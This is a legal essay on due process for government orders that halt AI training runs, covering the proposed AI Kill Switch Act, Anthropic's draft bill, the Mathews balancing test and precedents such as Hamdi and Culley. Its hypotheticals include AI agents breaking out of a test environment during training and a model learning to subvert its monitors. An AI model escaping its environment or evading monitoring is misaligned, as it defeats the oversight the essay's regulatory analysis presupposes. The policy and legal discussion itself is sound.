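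The definition of a covered company is a bigger obstacle. A covered company must operate a covered technology, offer "such technology" to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A half-trained model has no customers or revenue, so if "such technology" means the particular model, the bill can never apply to a training run. If it means any model of the covered kind, a company like Anthropic or OpenAI qualifies through the products it already sells, and the bill may also cover its runs in progress. The bill would not cover a startup training its first model on either reading.

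The other definitions are easier to meet. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The example run would pass that threshold by day 21. The exception for structured testing does not mention training. If a model learned to subvert its monitors during reinforcement learning, that could be a covered incident.

The July announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu is ambiguous about whether the bill covers undeployed models. It presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's internal tests, but describes the relevant incidents as ones where "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The department could remove some of the doubt, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology by rule every year, but it has no such power over the definition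 of an incident. As written, the bill probably does not give clear authority to halt a training run, and a developer with $288 million at stake would argue this in its first court filing.

### The timetable applied to Orders A and B

Order A would also have to fall outside the exception for testing. The breakout began in a test environment, but the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. Order B could not meet the definition of the trigger, because its only ground is an evaluation result. It is still useful to apply the deadlines to both orders, since Congress could widen the trigger without changing the deadlines.

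A developer that petitions at the last moment under Order A would get a decision by day 7, when the order expires anyway. Petitioning in the first hour would bring a decision by day 5 and save at most two days, or $9.6 million in chip time. This looks like the defect in *Barchi*, since the developer would be halted for most of the order's term before the government had to defend it. But *Mallen* also considers the likelihood of a mistake, and the developer has admitted the breakout. Such an order would probably be upheld, though it would be safer if officials had called the engineers first.

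For Order B, a decision by day 7 looks fast. A decision in the developer's favor could save up to 53 days, worth about $254 million. The five-day limit also has a precedent in the mining law in *Hodel*, which set the same limit for answering a request for relief. The weak point is the rule on silence, which would let the secretary ignore the petition, give no reasons and leave the developer to seek relief from the D.C. Circuit. That court ruled on Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts 205 days after the formal letter arrived, whereas Order B would expire after 60 days.

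The government could reply that the court can suspend the order in the meantime. The bill rules out automatic suspension only for the petition for reconsideration, and federal judges can generally postpone an agency's order to prevent irreparable harm. But in Anthropic's case, the court did not refuse such a request until April, at least four weeks after the letter. *Barchi* suggests that a ban on suspending an order is not unconstitutional by itself, because the Court rejected a claim that New York had discriminated against harness racing by imposing one there but not in thoroughbred racing. If the order stays in force, though, the hearing has to be quick.

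Another problem is that the secretary who ordered the shutdown also reviews it, based on a letter from a company that may not have seen the evidence. The law in *Mallen* required an appearance before the agency and a written explanation if the banker lost. The Court did not think he had an absolute right to present live witnesses, but he could argue his case in person. A developer under the Kill Switch Act might get no response, which would leave a court little to review. I expect judges would order the department to explain itself, but the developer would bear the cost of the delay.

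### What the other proposals would give the developer

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require a hearing before the government acts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

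The judge is an independent decision-maker, and the government carries the burden of proof from the start. Whether the company would always be present depends on whether the judge could issue a temporary restraining order. If the judge could not issue one, the draft would be too slow for Order A, where waiting two days put $180 million at risk.

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the court could prohibit a model's release or use, but the draft would bar every other official from suspending its development as well. Read literally, that could leave nobody in the federal government able to halt a training run. Critics told Stanciuc's publication and others that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it, but the part it named was the wording on state laws.

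The critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Halting only deployment leaves more time for a hearing, since the developer can keep working on the model while the parties argue. But it would do nothing about agents that break out during training.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. A right to sue would do little for a company without a deadline, because a company blocked for 205 days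 could win its case and find that its model was out of date.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further than the company's draft. He proposed, among other things, a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counted five branches of regulation in the piece but did not discuss hearings. A fixed wait for every company, like an industry-wide pause, would probably require no individual hearing. Blocking one company's run because officials consider it risky would require one, and if the risk is months away, the hearing should come before the block.

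### A model timetable

The timetable below applies to a halt that officials have ordered without prior process. It combines the speed of the Kill Switch Act with the independent decision-maker in Anthropic's draft.

| Time after the order | Step | Reason for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The official gives written grounds and orders the developer to preserve its checkpoints | The official must already know the grounds |
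| 24 hours | The agency hands over the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest | The file already exists, and the developer needs it to reply |
| 48 hours | A reviewer from outside the agency checks on paper for reasonable grounds | People whom police arrest without a warrant get a similar check within 48 hours |
| Day 3 | The developer replies in writing | This gives it 48 hours with the evidence |
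| Day 7 | After a technical conference, the reviewer decides whether the halt continues | A mistaken stop then costs at most $33.6 million in chip time |
| Day 21 | The reviewer holds a full hearing and decides with written reasons | An independent test can take two weeks, and the parties need a few days to study it |
| Every 30 days after that | The government must justify the halt again | The evidence may change |

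The 48-hour check comes from *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991). It is a brief, one-sided review of whether the police had probable cause. In *Culley*, Kavanaugh used it to argue that car owners could not demand more process for their property than arrested people get for their liberty. By the same reasoning, a developer could not insist on a full argument within two days. But a review of the documents by someone not involved in the case would catch an order without grounds, like Lutnick's letter of June 2026, before the developer had lost more than $9.6 million.

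For an order that lasts seven days or less, the reviewer should decide on day 4 instead of day 7. Under Order A, a ruling then could still end the halt three days early. The reviewer could also narrow the order, for example by letting the developer resume training without outside connections once engineers have found how the agents escaped.

Under Order B, the gain is larger. Suppose the day 7 decision ends half of the mistaken halts and the day 21 decision ends the rest. The average mistaken halt would cost

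0.5 × $33.6 million + 0.5 × $100.8 million = $67.2 million

in idle chips instead of $288 million. This is optimistic, because some mistakes would survive both decisions. Even three weeks of full-time work by ten specialists, at the earlier rate of $150 an hour, would cost less than one hour of the run.

The reviewer should apply a stricter standard the longer the halt lasts. Reasonable grounds are enough for the first 48 hours, as probable cause was in *Barchi*. On day 7, the government should have to show that its evidence is probably sound, meaning that the agents did what the log records or that the model has the ability the test was meant to measure. By day 21, the government should also have to show that this behavior or ability creates a serious danger that milder measures cannot control.

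Requiring the government to prove that disaster is more likely than not would be too strict. In the earlier screening example, a flagged run had a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, which would fail that standard but could still justify a pause if the potential harm were grave enough. A positive result on a second, independent test raised the figure to 77 percent. The hearing is set for day 21 to leave time for that test, and if a laboratory could not repeat the result, the reviewer would have a strong reason to lift the order.

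If the reviewer misses a decision deadline at 48 hours, day 7 or day 21, the halt on training should lapse, but the order to preserve the checkpoints should remain in force so that the evidence isn't lost. A federal judge could extend the halt once, for up to seven days, if the government showed good cause. The developer could ask for more time at any point, as the banker could in *Mallen*, because it bears most of the burden of waiting and may need longer to prepare.

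Under this rule, a government short of AI experts might still let a halt on a dangerous run lapse because it had three incidents at once. Without the rule, an understaffed agency could keep a safe run stopped for as long as it stayed understaffed. The judge's extension is meant to prevent such lapses, and if seven more days are too few, Congress should hire more reviewers.

The developer should be able to ask a federal district judge to suspend the halt after the 48-hour check. A district judge can hear engineers testify, while an appeals court like the D.C. Circuit normally works from the agency's file, which may contain little after two days. Judges would still weigh the danger to the public and would often refuse to suspend the halt.

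Officials should not be able to order deletion of the locked checkpoints before the day 21 decision, and the order should take effect no sooner than 30 days after that, so that the developer has time to ask a court to suspend it. Storing the checkpoints for those 30 days would cost almost nothing. If the developer asks for a suspension, the checkpoints should stay in storage until the judge rules.

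## The objection that the test decides nothing

In the balance for Order B, raising the daily chance of harm from 0.1 percent to 1 percent cut the break-even harm from $168 billion to $17 billion, and nobody can say which chance is right. Critics have long complained that a test like this lets judges reach whatever result they prefer. Their objection combines four complaints, some much stronger than others.

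### The factors share no unit

A judge can weigh two things against each other only if one scale can measure both. The Mathews factors include a person's loss, a chance of error and a public interest, and Justice Powell did not say how much each should count against the others. The judge therefore has to choose the weights, and can do so after deciding who should win.

Edward Rubin, a law professor, wrote in 1984 that weighing is "a useful approach for dealing with bananas" but less useful for factors like those in *Mathews*. Lawson, Ferguson and Montero defend the test in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2005), but they quote Rubin and concede his point. They think it is "embarrassingly easy" to show that the three factors fail as a tool for making or predicting decisions.

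The concession goes too far, because Posner's method reduces the three factors to two quantities, the loss that a reply would prevent and the harm that waiting would allow. When one is far larger than the other, the exact weight a judge gives each hardly matters. Under Order A, the expected harm from waiting was more than a hundred times the expected loss that a reply would prevent, so a judge could value the harm at a tenth of the government's figure and still let officials act before hearing a reply.

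Order B is harder if the harm includes deaths, because the judge then has to put a dollar value on lives. At $5 million a life, the figure Johnson used in his article on the black hole suits, the break-even harm of $168 billion equals 33,600 deaths. At $10 million, it equals 16,800. Doubling the value halves the number of deaths needed to break even, so the critics are right that the weights matter here. But a judge who refuses to price lives can still ask whether officials have any reason to think a disaster on that scale has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each day.

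### Nobody knows the inputs

People normally estimate a risk from how often the event has happened. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, and no American official is known to have halted a training run, so there is no record from which to estimate the danger or the risk of a mistaken halt. Each figure in the balance is therefore a guess, usually made by a party to the case.

Powell also had to decide without good figures. The parties in *Mathews* submitted widely varying estimates of what more hearings would cost, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not choose between them. Powell wrote that "no one can predict" how many more hearings there would be, and that experience suggested the cost "would not be insubstantial". He didn't need a more exact figure because he already thought the hearings would add little.

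A judge reviewing Order B can also combine the two quantities that nobody can measure, the daily chance of harm and the size of the harm, because only their product affects the result. That product is the expected damage per day from a model that really is dangerous, and officials may skip the two-day reply if it is above $168 million. Officials then have one figure to defend instead of two, and ordinary evidence about the run is relevant to it. This does not help when officials fear human extinction, because a harm that large outweighs the developer's loss even at probabilities too small for anyone to check.

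When there is no evidence either way, the result depends on who has to prove what, and the three factors don't determine that. In *Medina v. California* (1992), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested that courts decide it partly by asking whether the government has better access to the evidence than the defendant. California had presumed that Teofilo Medina was mentally fit to stand trial for murder and required him to prove otherwise. O'Connor agreed that the state could place the burden on him, because if it had to prove fitness, an inconclusive psychiatric examination would help the defendant, and he would have less reason to cooperate with the doctors.

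If an inconclusive second test ends the halt, the developer has a similar incentive to give the laboratory slow or partial access to the checkpoint. A reviewer could remove that incentive by requiring the government to justify the halt but counting any refusal of access against the developer.

*Mathews* also allows courts to correct their guesses later. *Adaptable Due Process*, a law review article, argues that large changes in welfare since *Goldberg* may require courts to weigh the factors again. After Congress rewrote the program in 1996, more recipients had jobs, and many had to choose between attending a hearing and going to work. Agencies also began to cut off benefits with automated decisions that recipients find difficult to challenge. Courts reviewing later halt orders could likewise learn from earlier ones and correct the first court's guesses.

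### Accuracy is the only value that counts

People want to be heard even when a hearing will not change the result, because an official who listens to them treats them with respect. The usual reading of the test leaves this out and counts only the mistakes a procedure prevents. If accuracy were all that mattered, an agency with a nearly infallible computer could cut off a family's income without speaking to them.

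Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, raised this objection in the year of the decision. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), he argued that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values behind due process, including dignity, participation and equality. He wrote that people who have no part in a decision about themselves suffer "alienation and a loss of that dignity and self-respect".

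According to Lawson and colleagues, the emphasis on accuracy began as a litigation choice. The government's lawyers were confident that oral hearings would add little to decisions based on medical reports, so they presented accuracy as the main purpose of a hearing. But Powell also counted society's "increased assurance that the action is just" as a benefit of procedure.

Later Supreme Court decisions support both sides on whether a hearing has value beyond preventing mistakes. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the Court held that students suspended from school without a hearing could recover a token dollar in damages even if they had deserved the suspension. A year later, it said the function of legal process is to minimize the risk of mistaken decisions.

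Dignity is a weak argument for an AI company, because a company has no self-respect to lose. Participation has more practical value, because the developer's own staff must carry out a halt order. Engineers who have heard the reasons and had a chance to answer would probably carry it out more carefully, and might be more willing to report the next incident.

The equality complaint has more force, because a calculation based on dollar losses gives more procedural protection to companies that spend more. Suppose a startup trains on 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 and receives the same disputed test result as in Order B. A mistaken 60-day pause would cost it at most $28.8 million, and the break-even harm would fall from $168 billion to $16.8 billion. Officials who feared a $50 billion disaster would have to hear the large company before pausing its training, but they could pause the startup's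 training without a prior hearing, even if the pause would bankrupt it.

A smaller run may be less dangerous, which would narrow this gap. A judge can also narrow it by considering how badly the developer needs the money, as Powell did with disabled workers. But the simplest remedy is a statute that requires the same notice for every developer, whatever its size.

### A framework from one side's brief

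Courts apply the Mathews test to license suspensions, towed cars and national security blacklists. But Powell took it from one side's brief in a benefits case, and nothing in his opinion shows that the justices meant it to govern every dispute about procedure. If they did not, a judge needs some further reason to use it for an AI halt.

Lawson and colleagues traced the test to the government's brief, which came from the office of Robert Bork, then the solicitor general, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court. The brief's three factors were nearly the same as Powell's, and they matched the three differences between Eldridge's case and *Goldberg* that the government had already argued in the trial court. The AFL-CIO, a labor federation supporting Eldridge, agreed that these were the right factors but argued that he should win under them. Powell then wrote that deciding what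 due process requires "generally" involves considering these three factors.

By 1979, the Supreme Court was calling the factors a "general approach for testing" procedures. In a 1981 case about a parent's right to a free lawyer, the Court described finding the factors' "net weight" and setting it against a presumption.

Lawson and colleagues think this was a mistake, and that the factors work well as a common vocabulary for arguing about fairness. Since the nineteenth century, the Court had been asking whether procedures were fair in the circumstances, and lawyers could never predict the answer with much confidence. On this view, the vagueness that critics blame on the test existed before it.

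The test's origin is weak evidence of whether it suits halts. The brief took each factor from earlier decisions, and the other side's allies accepted them, which is good evidence that the factors don't favor the government. Defending the test as a shared vocabulary avoids the charge of false precision by expecting less of the test. But that vocabulary gives limited help to an official who has an alarming test result and has to decide whether to call the developer before ordering a halt.

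The Supreme Court has twice refused to treat the test as universal. In *Medina v. California* (1992), it held that the test is the wrong framework for state criminal procedure, where a rule stands unless it offends a principle of justice "rooted in the traditions and conscience of our people". A halt order is civil, so *Medina* would matter mainly if a state prosecuted a developer for defying one.

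After finding $21,939 in cash in the home of Larry Dusenbery, a drug dealer, the FBI mailed him a certified letter in prison saying that it intended to keep the money. He argued that the government should have made sure he received the letter. In *Dusenbery v. United States* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, and said it had never viewed *Mathews* as "an all-embracing test". The Court judges government notice only by whether the method was reasonably calculated to reach the person.

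This would settle, without any balancing, whether the notice of a halt was adequate. An official who telephones a named executive instead of writing to the whole legal department has given adequate notice if there was good reason to expect that the call would reach the company.

### The doubts in *Hamdi* and *Culley*

The sharpest judicial criticism of the test came in a wartime U.S. Supreme Court case, *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). American forces had held Yaser Hamdi, a U.S. citizen captured in Afghanistan, as an enemy combatant in naval jails for more than two years without a charge or a hearing. The government said he had fought for the Taliban, and his father said he was an inexperienced aid worker.

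O'Connor, writing for four justices, applied the Mathews test by weighing Hamdi's freedom against the need to keep enemy fighters from returning to battle and the burden on officers of preparing for litigation. She concluded that he must receive notice of the facts behind his classification and a fair chance to rebut them before a neutral decision-maker. To limit the burden, she would let the government use hearsay and would presume its evidence correct until Hamdi rebutted it. Soldiers would not owe this process when they first captured someone.

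Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, objected to any balancing. He argued that the Constitution already required the government to try a citizen accused of fighting against his country, unless Congress suspended the writ of habeas corpus, the order by which courts free people held unlawfully. He mocked the use of a case about "the withdrawal of disability benefits!" and accused the plurality of inventing a procedure "as though writing a new Constitution".

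Justice Clarence Thomas also rejected the test, but he added that it would probably have favored the government if O'Connor had applied it correctly. He noted that she spent only two paragraphs on the government's interest and used much of that space to explain why the government's worries were misplaced. He argued that no interest is more compelling than national security, and that judges in wartime don't know how strong that interest is in a given case or how much of a burden more procedure would be. *Today's Trifecta* (2004), a law blog post on the decision, agreed with Thomas that Hamdi would have lost under the test if it had been applied correctly.

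O'Connor and Thomas thus applied the same three factors to the same facts and reached opposite answers. This is the best evidence for the critics, though Thomas was the only justice who would have let the government hold Hamdi with no more procedure than he had already received.

*Hamdi* helps a halted developer in one respect, because it required notice and a chance to reply even in wartime. But the government would answer that a company's money matters less than a man's freedom. It could also point out that Justice O'Connor's opinion did not require any process before the initial capture, which resembles an emergency halt.

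In *Culley*, the 2024 case about seized cars, Gorsuch went further than Scalia had. According to *High Court Forfeiture Case Has Seed for Due Process Test's Demise* (Bloomberg Law, 2024), by the appellate lawyer Keith Bradley, Gorsuch would confine the Mathews test to cases in which the government withholds benefits such as disability payments. When the government takes private property, the process it owes would depend on history, and judges would give no special consideration to the government's interests, however slow or costly a full hearing was.

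Only Thomas joined that opinion. Even so, Bradley advised lawyers to preserve the argument that the test does not apply and to discuss practice at the nation's founding. The Federalist Society's *An Observation About Culley v. Marshall* notes that Kavanaugh's majority opinion reviewed historical practice although he thought precedent had already settled the case. It raises the possibility that he did so to keep the votes of Gorsuch and Thomas, without whom he would have had only four. A developer should follow Bradley's advice, since its chips and checkpoints are private property, not government benefits.

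The test still has defenders. In *Culley*, the owners' lawyer, Shay Dvoretzky, told the U.S. Supreme Court that it is the default standard for civil cases because it considers both private and government interests. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Access to Justice* describes a brief that also called it the standard framework. O'Connor's earlier argument in *Medina* is the most useful for halts. She accepted that a long history can create a presumption that a procedure is constitutional, but thought a litigant should be able to rebut it, and she noted that modern administrative procedures had no historical practice to consult.

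### Two opinions on Order B

Suppose two judges review Order B and accept the earlier estimates of how often such halts are mistaken and how many mistakes a reply would prevent. A reviewer must decide within seven days whether the halt continues.

An opinion for the developer could read:

> The developer faced a loss of up to $33.6 million because of a test that nobody outside the agency had repeated. Most stops on such evidence are mistakes, and giving the developer two days to reply would prevent half of them. The agency answers that the model may be dangerous, but it identifies nothing that the model, or anyone with access to it, could have done on days 51 and 52. A test score is evidence of an ability, but not evidence that anyone had the chance to use it that week. The agency has not explained why notice could not come first, and the order violated due process.

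An opinion for the government could be just as short:

> The developer kept its checkpoints and will have a decision within seven days, so a mistaken stop would delay its work by a week and cost it some money. The test result is disputed, but three in ten stops based on such evidence catch a dangerous run. If this run is dangerous, the harm could be enormous, and nobody can predict when it would occur. Officials who know of a dangerous ability need not wait to find out how someone will use it. A prompt hearing after the stop is enough, and the order satisfied due process.

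The two judges disagree only about whether evidence of a dangerous ability is also evidence that harm could happen in the next two days. The first judge puts the formula's daily chance of harm near zero unless officials have more specific evidence, while the second infers a real chance from the test score itself. With a seven-day review, the reply is worth having only if the expected damage from a dangerous model is below about $20 million a day, and the score alone doesn't show whether it is.

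The Mathews test cannot settle this disagreement, because Powell told courts to weigh the government's interest but did not say how officials must prove it. Other precedents conflict on this point. *Hesai*, which requires a particularized need, supports the first judge, while *Holder*, which defers to the government, supports the second. The first judge seems to have the better argument, because the question is whether the halt could wait two days, and officials can produce evidence about that.

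The judges would still agree on much of the rest. Both would require the later hearing, and neither would let officials delete the checkpoints before it. An honest judge could hardly rule for the government if the statute provided no review for 60 days, or for the developer if agents were loose on outside computers.

Systematic evidence on how predictably courts apply the test is scarce, so it is hard to say how often judges disagree in this way. The two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in 2026 reached opposite results on due process, but they were applying different statutes. *Mackey v. Montrym* is a clearer example, because nine justices considered the same procedure and split five to four. Posner's parking and towing cases were easy by comparison. Judges are most likely to disagree when the stakes are high on both sides and the facts are uncertain, as they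 are in most halts based on a disputed evaluation.

### What would replace the balance

Critics who want a firmer rule have several to choose from. The table shows how Order B would fare under each.

| Rule | Order B | What it settles | Who still has a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical practice | Depends on the comparison | Whether the cost of a hearing counts | The judge who picks the comparison |
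| Good-faith judgment of the executive | The stop stands | Almost everything | The official |
| A fixed list of emergencies | The developer gets a reply first | Cases clearly on or off the list | Whoever drafts and interprets the list |
| Deadlines set by statute | The stop stands but lapses | How long an unreviewed stop can last | The reviewer, and officials who issue a second order |

#### Historical practice

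The historical method goes back to *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856). The Treasury had seized, without going to court, the land of a customs collector who owed it money. The Supreme Court looked for established practices in English law that settlers had kept in America. It found that governments had long collected from such debtors by summary means, and it upheld the seizure.

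English history has no example of a halted training run, so a judge would have to find a comparison. Officials could pull down a house in the path of a fire without a hearing, so a judge who compared the run to that house would uphold Order B. If the comparison were a workshop that annoyed its neighbors, the government would normally have had to go to court first. The run arguably falls between the two, like a cellar full of unlit gunpowder. A judge with a strong view of AI risk could choose the comparison that fits that view, much as a critic fears that judges choose weights under *Mathews*.

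A court may also find no tradition to rely on. In *Medina*, the justices found no settled practice on who must prove a defendant's fitness for trial, so they asked whether the rule was fundamentally unfair in operation.

Older case law gives firmer guidance on a narrower question, whether and when a developer must get an oral hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for street improvements after letting them object only in writing. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief", and that the hearing had to come before the tax became irrevocable. By that standard, a developer singled out by a halt would be entitled to an oral hearing at some stage, and under Order C the hearing would have to come before anyone deleted the checkpoints. The case does not settle whether officials may impose Order B's 60-day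 pause before the hearing.

#### A categorical rule for emergencies

The broadest rule of this kind comes from *Moyer v. Peabody* (1909), in which Colorado's governor had detained a union leader during an insurrection. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for a unanimous Court that "public danger warrants the substitution of executive process for judicial process." Thomas relied on *Moyer* in *Hamdi*, reading it to require only that the executive decide in good faith that the detention is necessary for public safety, even if the decision is mistaken.

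Under Thomas's reading, Order B would stand as long as the official sincerely feared the model. A court could still examine good faith, as Lin did in finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, but that ruling came six months after the first order. A developer would have little chance of proving bad faith within 60 days. The rule is easy for judges to apply because it leaves nearly every decision to the official whose mistake the hearing is meant to catch.

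A narrower rule would list the emergencies that excuse notice, such as agents active outside the developer's network or a theft in progress. Officials could stop the run at once under Order A, but they would have to hear the developer before issuing Order B, because a test score is not on the list. The rule would also make it harder for an official to claim an emergency against a company the administration dislikes.

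Legislators still have to do the balancing when they write the list. Suppose they require a two-day reply whenever the only evidence is a disputed test. In the earlier example of 1,000 tested runs, the replies clear 47.5 safe runs, which saves about $1.6 billion if each mistaken stop would have lasted seven days. The 40 dangerous runs continue for two days each, and at a 0.1 percent daily chance of disaster, those 80 days produce 0.08 disasters on average. The rule is worthwhile if a disaster would cost less than about $20 billion, which is also the break-even figure for a single Order B with a seven-day review.

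The answer is the same because a legislature writing the rule must do the same balancing for a whole class of orders at once, using the same guesses. The public can at least see the choice before any company is involved. But a legislature will leave out dangers it did not foresee, and officials will stretch the listed ones to cover them. The AI Kill Switch Act's broad definition of a loss of control would make such stretching easy.

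#### Deadlines fixed by statute

Scalia's dissent in *Hamdi* describes a strict deadline in England's Habeas Corpus Act of 1679, which made no exception for war. The authorities had to release a prisoner accused of high treason unless they indicted and tried him by the second court term after his arrest.

The lapsing rule in the timetable above would be a modern version for halts. Nobody would need to argue about whether the delay was reasonable, and a developer would know on the first day how much an unreviewed mistake could cost.

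The deadline would not determine what the reviewer should decide on day 7. If the agency and the developer still disagreed about the test, the reviewer would have to judge the same evidence as the two judges above, though with the help of a reply and a technical conference. A judge would also have to decide whether to grant any extension for good cause.

Officials could also let the first order lapse and issue another the next morning. Thomas Jefferson recommended a version of this in a 1788 letter to James Madison, arguing that the government had no need to suspend habeas corpus during a rebellion because a suspect could be "taken and tried, retaken and retried" while the danger lasted. He added that the suspect should be able to claim damages from the government, a remedy developers usually lack. A statute could forbid a second order based on the same evidence, but the parties would then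 argue about whether repeating a test produced new evidence.

A statutory deadline would not make *Mathews* irrelevant either. Congress cannot provide less process than the Constitution requires, so a developer could still argue that seven days was too long to wait. The judge would then apply the *Mallen* factors, which are close to the *Mathews* test.
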